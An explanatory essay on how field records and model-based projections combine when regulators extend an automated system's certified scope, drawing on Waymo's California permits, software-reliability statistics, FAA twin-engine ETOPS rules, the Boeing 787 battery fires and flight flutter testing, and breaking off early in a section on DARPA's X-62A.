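# Combining field evidence and projections when extending an AI system's certified autonomy

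## The decision and the two kinds of evidence

Regulators and developers usually let an automated system act alone only under stated conditions, such as on certain roads, for certain patients, or within a certain distance of an airport. These conditions, and the degree of independence allowed within them, make up the system's *certified scope*. A decision to widen that scope is an *extension*, and it can draw on two kinds of evidence. *Field evidence* is the record of how the system has performed in real use, including its failures, its near misses and how much it has been used. A *projection* is a prediction of performance from a model, a simulation, an engineering analysis or an extrapolated test result. A projection can cover new conditions that the field record does not, but only by relying on assumptions. Much of the difficulty lies in judging how far each kind of evidence can make up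 for what the other lacks.

On 28 January 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to carry paying passengers in more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The commission's staff approved the request on 14 August. The approval covers 18 counties and lets Waymo more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

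### What an approval allows

Waymo needed approval from two state agencies, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a manufacturer must describe to the DMV the "operational design domain", the conditions in which its cars are designed to work, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To enter a new area, the manufacturer must file an amended application and wait for approval. The DMV approved Waymo's amended application in November 2025. The CPUC then examines the company's plan for passengers, such as how they find the right car and reach a person for help.

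The DMV approved a broad domain. Within the mapped area, Waymo may drive on every type of road, including freeways, at any legal speed, at any hour, and in rain or fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road.

Approval does not mean that anyone has demonstrated safety across the whole scope. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) compares such an approval to a driver's licence, which the authority grants when it has enough assurance for the purpose at hand, even without proof. The authority can also withdraw part of the permission. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Many AI systems have no outside authority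 over them. For a software agent, the only approval is often the developer's own decision to release it, so the developer both seeks the approval and grants it.

San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's request because it feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, as evidence of which it cited the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. The CPUC staff ruled the objection out of order because the DMV is responsible for road safety, but they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Both sides used San Francisco to predict what would happen in San Diego. Waymo cited its success, writing that experience had shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments", and promised a validation process before going driverless in any new area. It was more careful in claiming to have made roads safer, and limited that claim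 to the places where it already operated.

### Five directions of extension

San Diego and Sacramento are *new conditions*. The system is the same, but it will meet other streets, other weather and other drivers.

A developer may instead want *more units or users*. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 of them on American highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Even if each truck's failure rate stays the same, a larger fleet can have many more failures. Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves a probability of about 10% of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Units in a large fleet also share causes of failure, such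 as a power outage.

Longer tasks have more chances to go wrong. If each step fails independently with probability p, a task of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per step, a task of 20 steps fails 18% of the time and a task of 100 steps fails 63% of the time. Late steps may also start from situations that short tasks never produce, so the 1% rate may not apply to them.

California's permits for heavy trucks progress toward *less human supervision*, from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to driverless deployment. Kodiak, a truck developer, holds a permit for the first stage, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*. Finally, an extension can cover a *changed version* of the system, either a new vehicle like the Ojai or a software update. An assessor then has to ask whether the old record still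 applies to it.

Waymo's request covered both new territory and a new vehicle. Tate and colleagues describe a more cautious sequence for a reconnaissance drone that has trouble with wind and obstacles. The authority licenses it first for light winds over flat ground, then for either heavier winds or obstructed terrain but not both together, and finally for general use.

### Field evidence and its weak points

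The main advantage of field evidence is that it can reveal hazards nobody anticipated. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars have entered flooded streets, passed school buses with their stop arms out, and shut down during a power outage.

To turn such events into a rate, we need the *exposure*, the amount of use over which they occurred. Land Line reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026 up to 19 November. It gave no mileage, so readers cannot tell whether Waymo's count is high because its vehicles crash more often per mile or because they drive more miles.

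Where the exposure is known, a short calculation gives the worth of a clean record. Suppose that a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean run became surprising, say a one-in-twenty event? Set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. A thousand failure-free trials give an upper bound of about 0.3% per trial at 95% confidence. Put the other way round, a system that fails three times in a thousand still has about one chance in twenty of passing a thousand trials clean.

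The 95% is confidence in the classical sense. It describes how rarely a system worse than the bound would have passed the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. People easily misread it as the probability that the system meets the bound. The bound holds only for the same system facing the same mix of situations.

A failure rate of three in a thousand is also a poor standard for anything dangerous, and the failures that matter may be far rarer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running, so no operator's log would contain most of those faults.

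Logs also miss more common events. A near miss goes unrecorded unless somebody reports it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, would prefer to count every failure that could have caused an accident, but accept that an assessor may have to count only serious accidents, because those are logged. Serious accidents are the rarest of these events, so counting only them provides less statistical evidence.

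When human supervisors prevent failures, those failures don't appear in the field evidence. If a safety driver takes the wheel in time, the log records a "disengagement" where there might have been a crash, and nobody knows what the car would have done. Waymo notes that its trained drivers may take over whenever they see fit and are more likely to do so in atypical traffic, where an assessor would most like to see how the car drives without intervention. A falling number of disengagements can mean a better car, easier routes or drivers who are less quick to take over, and Zhao and colleagues reject it as a basis for safety claims.

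Meanwhile the software changes, and a repair may remove one fault but introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Zhao and colleagues are more lenient about small changes. They say a constant failure rate may serve as a first approximation if a simple, non-learning safety subsystem catches most of the learning parts' errors. After a major update or a move to another country, they treat the rate as a new unknown.

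The last weakness matters most when extending autonomy to new places. A failure rate is an average over an *operational profile*, the relative frequency with which different situations arise in use. For example, a car might fail on one in 100,000 ordinary trips but one in 100 trips through floodwater. In a city where one trip in 10,000 meets a flood, it would fail about 1.1 times per 100,000 trips. In a city where one trip in 100 does, the same car would fail about 11 times per 100,000. The first city's record could be long and accurate and still be wrong by a factor of ten for the second. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from site to site, and add that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one software environment against another. The correction is easy when the frequencies are known, as they are in this example, but hard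 when the first city has never had a flood, because its record then contains no trips through floodwater.

### Projections and theirs

Projections exist because a system cannot have a record in conditions it has not met. But a projection can assume the wrong curve. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, shows this with a program that testers debugged step by step. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the six points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the program had to control an aircraft with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, then at ten inputs a second its failure probability per input could be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The line, if extended, reaches this level after 23 repairs. But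 six points give no reason to think it stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude. Even if it did, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal running speed.

A projection also leaves out whatever its maker did not think of. Engineers often derive a reliability model from the design, so the model inherits the design's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of models in which control always passes between a program's modules as the designer planned, so the models exclude control-flow errors.

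Simulation has the same gap on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If the simulated streets are always dry, those 10 billion miles provide no evidence about floods. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) grant that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the oracle (the rule that decides whether an output was right).

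Assuming that failures are independent can also make a system built from mediocre parts look reliable. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or one in a hundred million per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, it could be as high as about one in a hundred per hour. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were so much more common than independence predicts that they could reject the assumption of independence at the 99% level.

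### Joining the two with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update an assessor's confidence in a claim using field evidence. The assessor multiplies the *prior confidence*, held before seeing the field record, by the probability of that record if the claim is true, then does the same for the alternative. The *posterior confidence* is the first product divided by the sum of the two.

Take an invented system that is either good, failing once in 10,000 trials, or poor, failing once in 500. Simulation and design review leave the assessor at 50% for "good". The system then runs 1,000 trials without a failure. A good system would do so with probability 0.905 and a poor one with probability 0.135, so the posterior confidence is

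(0.5 × 0.905) / (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.87.

An assessor who started at 10% would end at 43% after the same thousand trials. If one of those trials had failed, the first assessor would have gone from 50% down to 25%. The projections inform the prior, and the field evidence is used to update it. The size of the update depends on how differently the good and the poor system would have behaved over that exposure.

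### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

If both possible systems are safer, with the good one failing once in a billion hours and the poor one once in a million, both would almost certainly pass a 1,000-hour test. The assessor who began 50% confident that the system was the good one would be 50.02% confident after it passed, so the result provides almost no evidence about which system it is.

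This is the core of the argument that Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, published in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, which they represent by treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. After t hours without failure, that observer has a 50:50 chance of seeing another t hours without one, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires having already observed a billion.

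Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that a single failure is weak statistical evidence anyway.

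If the test contributes so little, most of the confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much for a system that must have an even chance of surviving a million hours and has passed 1,000 hours of testing. They look for prior beliefs that would allow an observer to declare the requirement met. In one solution, the observer must have given the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test began, and in another, 49.9%. The test therefore raises the probability by only 4.2 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

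Such a prior needs grounds of its own, and these run short as well. A developer may point to a method that has always worked. But after n successes in n projects, an assessor who began in ignorance should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which for ten successes is 92%. That is respectable, and nowhere near the confidence that a one-in-a-billion claim calls for. Bishop and colleagues warn of a further trap: assessors who must supply a complete prior distribution often pick one for mathematical convenience, and then cannot defend what follows from it. (Their remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, asks only for the beliefs that an assessor can justify.)

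Regulators differ in the evidence they require. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation regulators require no statistical demonstration for design faults and accept evidence that developers followed demanding practices. British nuclear regulators want both excellence in production and independent checks that include statistical testing, usually for systems that are one of several layers of protection. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not allow claims of better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

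Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 review that a probability, even a disappointing one, at least lets assessors see how much doubt is left. They disagree with engineers who think the 1993 arithmetic vindicates the aviation approach because there is no point in asking for a number no one can prove. They deny having set any fixed numerical limit, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the available evidence. For extensions they seem to have the better case, because a decision-maker can't use a certificate of good practice to say what another year of clean operation has added.

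### Safety cases and the tested envelope

A *safety case* is the document that should bring all this together. It contains a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence, and an argument that connects them and states its assumptions. Tate and colleagues use the wider term "dependability case", which also covers security and effectiveness. Bishop and colleagues note that under ANSI/UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, developers are expected to keep updating the case with evidence from operation, so that unexpected field results can overturn earlier assumptions.

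Anyone arguing for an extension has to show where the evidence stops. The system's *tested envelope* is the range of conditions in which anyone has gathered evidence about it. A prediction inside that range is an interpolation, and one beyond it is an extrapolation. Interpolation is safer, though less safe for software than for steel. A beam that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will hold at 15. Software can fail between two tested points because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, its failures come from particular combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable strain. Suppose the drone has flown in high winds over open ground and in light winds among trees. High winds among trees are within the tested ranges of wind and terrain, but nobody has evidence about the two together.

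A system's certified scope can differ from the conditions it has been tested in, and its permit does not show the difference. Waymo's permit covered freeways throughout its mapped area, which by then included San Diego and Sacramento. But within California, the company had offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

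## Twin-engine airliners: three routes to flying farther from an airport

The American rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport deal with the same kind of extension as certifying an AI system for more autonomy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide when an aircraft with a good record near airports could also fly far from them. It eventually specified how much service experience a manufacturer needs, and what analysis and testing it will accept instead.

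### Why the limit is a time

If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine, it can fly on the other, but the crew have to divert to an airport and depend on the remaining engine until they land. The basic US rule keeps twins within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed in still air. The FAA extended this to 75 minutes over the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, when airlines wanted to fly twins to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. FAA (2007) recounts this history in the preamble to the rule that made the system permanent. Flights beyond the basic limit are called *extended operations*, or ETOPS.

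A simplified calculation shows how diversion time and engine reliability trade off. Suppose that each engine shuts down at a rate of r per hour and that a diversion takes T hours. In any hour of cruise, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 2r. The chance that the other one then stops before landing is about r × T. The chance of losing both is therefore about

2 × r² × T

per hour of flight. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and a three-hour diversion, this comes to 2.4 in a billion. Because the shutdown rate is squared, halving it makes up for a diversion four times as long. The FAA's own risk model also arrives at 0.02 as the rate that makes a 180-minute diversion acceptable.

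Multiplying the two chances is valid only if the engines fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli questioned for programs that vote. Both engines draw on the same fuel, so a fuel problem can stop both. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed in North America without power because it had taken on too little fuel, and in 2001 an Airbus A330 glided to the Azores after a leak its crew had not recognised. The FAA responded by requiring an alert that warns the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert.

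### Approval through service

Appendix K of the airworthiness rules, which the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* reproduces, gives the manufacturer of a twin-engine airplane three ways to qualify. Each approval covers one combination of airframe and engine. The airline needs a separate approval for its maintenance, crews and flight planning.

On the service route, the world fleet of that combination must first accumulate 250,000 engine-hours. Fifty aircraft each flying ten hours a day would reach that total in about eight months. The FAA may accept fewer hours if there are "compensating factors", such as experience with the engine on another aircraft, but the candidate's own hours must still make up a significant part of the total.

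The fleet must also keep its rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over the latest 12 months, below a limit that is lower for longer diversion times. The last two columns of the table show how many shutdowns to expect from a fleet exactly at the limit.

| Approved diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected in 15,000 engine-hours | Expected in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
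| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.5 |

A fleet with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. So even the service route includes a projection that the corrective actions will work.

Besides counting shutdowns, the manufacturer must report the circumstances and cause of each one, along with every occasion on which an engine kept running but did not deliver the thrust the crew wanted. It must then show an effective fix for each, unless nobody can find the cause, no fix is technically feasible, or the fleet already meets the limit of 0.02 or 0.01. Boeing and General Electric proposed looser wording. The FAA thought this would let a manufacturer with a poor record stop fixing problems once its predicted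 rate just met the limit, and refused because it wanted a margin for unforeseen problems.

The FAA does not revoke an airline's approval on the shutdown rate alone. It looks for a common cause first, because one event can dominate a small fleet's rate. In its example, 100 twins flying ten hours a day can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay under a rate of 0.01, while a single shutdown puts ten such aircraft over that rate for a year.

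The world-fleet rate also reflects a different mix of flying from long ocean crossings, because it counts every flight, including short ones that never leave the coast. According to data in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), shutdowns are 6 to 16 times as frequent during take-off as on average, and rarest in cruise, the phase that matters for a long diversion. An average over all flights therefore probably overstates the ordinary risk in mid-ocean, but it can also hide a fault that appears only after hours in very cold air.

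### Replacing service with analysis and tests

A manufacturer can take the early route to seek approval before the aircraft has any service record. It must review the relevant failures of its previous aircraft and show what it has done to prevent them on the new one. It must also design the engine installation to avoid shutdowns. If it relies on analysis to show this, the analysis must target the same shutdown rate, 0.02 or 0.01, used in the service route. A complete engine installation must undergo an endurance test of 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and engineers then take it apart and inspect the pieces. The manufacturer must separately test any technology that is new to it and try out its maintenance procedures.

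The next step is the *airplane demonstration*, a flight-test programme with at least one complete aircraft. It includes maximum-length flights with maximum-length diversions, some on one engine. The crew must cope with the worst system failures that could occur in service and land at the kinds of airport airlines would use in a diversion. The aircraft must also stand repeatedly in humid and bad weather and then make a long flight at cruising altitude, because moisture trapped in an engine's control lines can freeze there.

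The combined route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service. It replaces this airplane demonstration with the smaller flight test from the service route, in which the manufacturer must show that the crew can safely complete a diversion with one engine out and other serious failures. The rest of the early route still applies, including the ground endurance test, the analysis of earlier aircraft and the tracking of new problems.

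### What a run without shutdowns proves

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would average 0.3 shutdowns in 15,000 hours and five in 250,000. The chance of no shutdowns is 74% over the shorter period and 0.7% over the longer one.

By the rule of three, 15,000 clean hours show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.2 per 1,000 hours, which is ten times the limit for 180 minutes. If 250,000 hours were clean, the rate would be below 0.012, which meets the 180-minute limit but narrowly misses the FAA's stricter limit for longer times. Meeting the stricter limit would take 300,000 clean hours.

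Appendix K allows some shutdowns, though. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours meets the 0.02 limit exactly, yet at the same level of confidence its true rate could be as high as 0.042. The service route is long enough to reveal an engine with a shutdown rate several times the limit, but it cannot show that an engine with an observed rate at the limit has a true rate that low.

Boeing had carried out much of the early programme for the 737 Next Generation without the long flight test, and the FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service. The fleet reached that mark in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first shutdown came on 9 May, at about 30,000 hours, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, well above the 0.05 limit. (An engine with a true rate of 0.085 would still have a 28% chance of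 running 15,000 hours without a shutdown.) The six shutdowns had three root causes, and the fleet was accumulating hours so fast that new failures occurred before engineers had fixed the known ones. The FAA waited until the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020.

The FAA published this history in 2003 and still made 15,000 hours of service part of the combined route four years later. There is a reasonable case for this, because the hours replace only the airplane demonstration, which is a few hundred hours of flying. Flying 15,000 hours on many aircraft is clearly a better way to find rare faults. The FAA doubted that even a 1,000-flight test would have found the 737's problems, since nearly 30,000 hours in service had not. But airline service near the coast will not include a three-hour diversion on one engine, so the smaller flight test has to cover that.

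### The Boeing 777

The early route began with the Boeing 777. Boeing applied for certification in 1990 and wanted 180-minute approval on the day the FAA certified the aircraft, when it would have no service record. The FAA agreed to consider this under conditions it wrote for the 777 alone. *Special Conditions* (1994) had five elements: design to prevent shutdowns, lessons from earlier aircraft, extra tests, a comparison of the failures in testing with those of approved aircraft, and a system for tracking problems through at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service. The FAA wrote that "No single element is sufficient by itself", but it judged the five together an acceptable substitute for experience.

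The tests were larger than for any earlier airliner. One engine of each type had to run 3,000 simulated flights (cycles) on the ground, and one complete aircraft with each engine type had to make at least 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. The FAA chose 3,000 because, in the aircraft it had previously assessed for extended operations, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within that many cycles. Most were basic flaws in design or manufacture, which thorough testing can find, and few were random breakdowns. The FAA also observed that aircraft with few problems in testing had generally had few in service.

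Some commenters on the draft were not convinced. One proposed allowing 120 minutes at certification and 180 only after further service, with 20,000 engine-hours required for engines derived from existing ones and 50,000 for new technology. Another objected that no completely new aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes from the start.

The FAA responded with the example of the Airbus A320. Its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 hours four months after it entered service, seven times the limit, and took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the engines had shut down only twice in two years, and the FAA concluded that they had been mature from the beginning. The FAA may be right, since the rate stayed low afterwards, but if two shutdowns are too few to show that the engines were unreliable in the first year, they can't establish that the engines were reliable either.

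The FAA agreed with critics that the tests could not establish a failure rate with any real confidence, so it did not require the 777 to meet a numerical shutdown rate before approval. Instead, a board of FAA specialists would judge each failure and its repair.

The first aircraft finished its 1,000 flights in May 1995. The programme included a three-hour flight on one engine and 90 flights that United Airlines ran as if in normal service, according to Norris's *Flight International* report on the handover of the first 777. On 30 May the FAA approved the version with Pratt & Whitney engines to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, and it entered service in June.

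The European Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) were more cautious. They had said they would allow at most 120 minutes at entry into service, and would raise this to 180 for the General Electric version only after 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable operation. They seem to have wanted to base each engine's diversion time on its own service record. They treated the Airbus A330 the same way. FlightGlobal reported that the General Electric version, with a year of service, received 180 minutes, the Pratt & Whitney version 120, and the Rolls-Royce version, about to reach its first customer in Hong Kong, 90. By May 1998 the gap with the FAA had narrowed. When the FAA approved the longer 777-300 for extended operations on the day it was certified, Boeing (1998) expected the JAA to grant 180 minutes later that month.

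The 777's record partly supports the FAA's decision. Each of the three engine types went at least a year without a shutdown. Their 12-month shutdown rates later peaked at 0.016 for Rolls-Royce, 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney and, for a single month, 0.021 for General Electric. The JAA's 50,000 hours might not have revealed much more, since an engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 0.02 limit has a 37% chance of completing them without a shutdown.

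Airlines and manufacturers discovered significant design problems with all three engines after approval. The FAA admitted in 2003 that the shutdown rates would have been much higher if each occurrence of these problems had ended in a shutdown. Some problems came from maintenance. The FAA linked two Pratt & Whitney shutdowns in 1996 to plastic shipping caps that mechanics had left in oil lines during a fleet-wide upgrade. This error could in principle affect both engines of the same aircraft.

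When engineers took the 3,000-cycle engines apart, they noted abnormal parts but classed them as minor deviations. The same conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions in service. The flight test included little of the long, cold cruise that the approval would cover. Its planners had wanted many take-offs, because most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, so only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more. The FAA proposed requiring a full inspection and analysis of the test engines, and turning the flight test into a demonstration of what the aircraft can do on long flights and diversions. Both changes are now in Appendix K.

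The FAA also revised its account of what the method achieves. In 1994 it said the process was designed to produce the same reliability as service experience. In 2003 it wrote that design and testing do not assure this, but provide an acceptable starting level. The regulator then relies on prompt reports of new problems and on its power to order repairs or withdraw the approval. This worked for the 777, whose fleet was small at first, but it is much harder when a fleet grows quickly, as the 737's did.

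### The 787's batteries

Problems with systems other than the engines can also force a diversion, so approval also depends on safety assessments of those systems, including electrical power. One such assessment failed on the Boeing 787. On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The battery served the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity. Later that month a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight.

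Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Deborah Hersman, then chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gave this figure at a briefing covered in AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013). The fleet had two such events in its first 100,000 hours, as AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reported. If Boeing's figure had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more would have been about one in 20,000.

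The safety assessments wrongly assumed that a short circuit inside a battery cell would at worst make that cell vent, with no fire and no spread to its neighbours. *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a mailing-list discussion, includes the relevant passage of the NTSB's report and adds that the failure analysis was apparently based on service data from 14,000 cells of a similar design. So the prediction probably drew on some field evidence, though not from this battery in this aircraft. Boeing's certification tests had also found no spread from cell to cell, but in Boston a short circuit in one of the eight cells set off the adjacent ones.

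The NTSB's summary, *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, criticised Boeing for having no design requirements to limit the most severe effects of a short circuit. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that the NTSB also found manufacturers had too little guidance on identifying and justifying the key assumptions in a safety assessment.

The 787 already had approval for 180-minute diversions when the batteries failed. It could not have earned that approval through 250,000 engine-hours of service, because 100,000 flight hours on a twin are only 200,000 engine-hours, and those were split between two makes of engine. The approval must have been based largely on analysis and tests.

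The full service route would probably have shown that the predicted rate of one battery event in 10 million hours was wrong before the FAA let the aircraft fly three hours from an airport. Two events in 100,000 hours suggest a rate of about one in 50,000 hours, although so few events allow only a rough estimate. At that rate, a twin that accumulates 250,000 engine-hours, or 125,000 flight hours, would have a 92% chance of at least one battery event. With the 15,000 engine-hours of the combined route, the chance would be only 14%. No realistic period of service could have confirmed a rate as low as the predicted one.

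Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide, and in April 2013 the FAA ordered modifications to the batteries. The 180-minute approval still stood when flights resumed. In May 2014 the FAA raised it to 330 minutes, six months before the NTSB adopted its final report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

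## Flight testing: widening the permitted limits one step at a time

Test crews extend an aircraft's speed limit in small steps, whereas the FAA approved the 777 for three-hour diversions in a single decision. The crews fly a little faster than before, measure how the structure responds, and use the result to decide whether to go faster again. They work this way because flutter can destroy an aircraft within seconds.

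### Flutter

Flutter is a vibration that draws its energy from the airflow. A gust bends and twists a wing slightly, the twist changes the lift, and the changed lift bends the wing again. At low speed the motion dies away, but at a high enough speed the air can add more energy in each cycle than the motion loses, and the vibration grows until something breaks.

The damping ratio, ζ, measures how fast a vibration dies away. Each cycle multiplies the size of the vibration by about e^(−2πζ). At a damping of 3% the vibration shrinks by 17% per cycle, and at zero it continues unchanged. At −1% it grows by about 6% per cycle and doubles in 11 cycles. If the wing vibrates ten times a second, that takes roughly a second, which leaves the pilot little time to slow down.

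According to Kehoe's *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (1995), the usual practice before 1935 was to fly an aircraft to top speed and see whether the structure stayed stable. That year a German engineer, von Schlippe, began to shake aircraft in flight with a spinning off-centre weight. The structure's response grew as the aircraft neared its flutter speed, so he could estimate that speed from slower flights. German crews used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered during a test and crashed. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate equipment for shaking the structure and measuring its response.

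### How a step works

Before each flight, engineers use a model of the structure and the airflow to predict the damping at the next test speed. The crew fly at that speed and shake the aircraft, and the engineers compare the measured damping with the prediction. If the two agree, the crew may go on to the next speed. If the damping is lower than predicted, the team stops. They then either correct the model and continue in smaller steps, or accept a lower speed limit.

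In an invented example, the model predicts damping of 4.0% at 400 knots and 3.4% at 420, a fall of 0.03 percentage points per knot. If that trend continued, damping would reach zero and flutter would begin at 533 knots. The crew measure 3.9% at 400 knots, which is close to the prediction, and go on to 420, where they measure 3.0%. The aircraft flies without trouble at both speeds, but the measured damping is falling by 0.045 points per knot, and at that rate flutter would begin at 487 knots. The team should stop, because the model it would use to choose the next speed overpredicted the damping at 420 knots.

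Engineers use the model's prediction to choose the next test, then compare it with the measurement to decide whether they can trust the model again. This works only if an error in the model would cause a detectable difference between the two. If the damping readings had been uncertain by half a percentage point, a reading of 3.0% would not have contradicted the predicted 3.4%, and the crew would have flown faster without having tested the model. Before each step, the engineers therefore have to write down the predicted value and the largest discrepancy they will accept, and confirm that their instruments can detect a discrepancy of that size.

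Even good measurements give only a rough estimate of the flutter speed. With a typical error of 0.3 points in each reading, the trend in the example could put it anywhere from about 465 to 545 knots. Real damping may not fall in a straight line either. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and that crews still have to fly close to the flutter speed to detect it. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003) reports that Rick Lind and Marty Brenner of NASA advised relying heavily on methods based on flight data once the aircraft reaches high-speed test points. At low speeds the measurements show little sign of the coming instability, so the team depends more on the model.

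### The margin beyond the last test

Since the final prediction can still be wrong, the US rule for large airliners adds a margin. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires designers to show that the aircraft is free from flutter up to 15% beyond its design dive speed, which is above the normal operating limit and which the aircraft must be able to withstand. CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, last checked in February 2026, has the same figure. An earlier version, in an FAA document (2022), used 20% but allowed a smaller margin if the aircraft was unlikely to reach that speed and had enough damping at the dive speed.

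The force of the air rises with the square of speed, so a 15% margin in speed is a 32% margin in air pressure on the wing. In the invented example, the original prediction of 533 knots would have allowed a dive speed of about 463 knots. The corrected prediction of 487 knots allows only 423 knots, three knots above the speed the crew had just flown.

Engineers cover the extra 15% with analysis, wind-tunnel tests and ground vibration tests rather than flight tests, so that part of the approval remains a projection. But the rule also requires enough stability at every speed up to the dive speed, with no large and rapid loss along the way. A sharp drop in damping just below the dive speed would make any extrapolation past it suspect.

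### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. In 2022 and 2023, machine-learning agents flew it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the military research agency DARPA. The programme used dogfighting to test whether pilots could trust such software.

The work began in simulation with DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which explored whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams entered agents that ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that the agents fought each other, DARPA-supplied opponents and expert human pilots in a detailed simulation of the F-16. The algorithms went undefeated against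 a military pilot.

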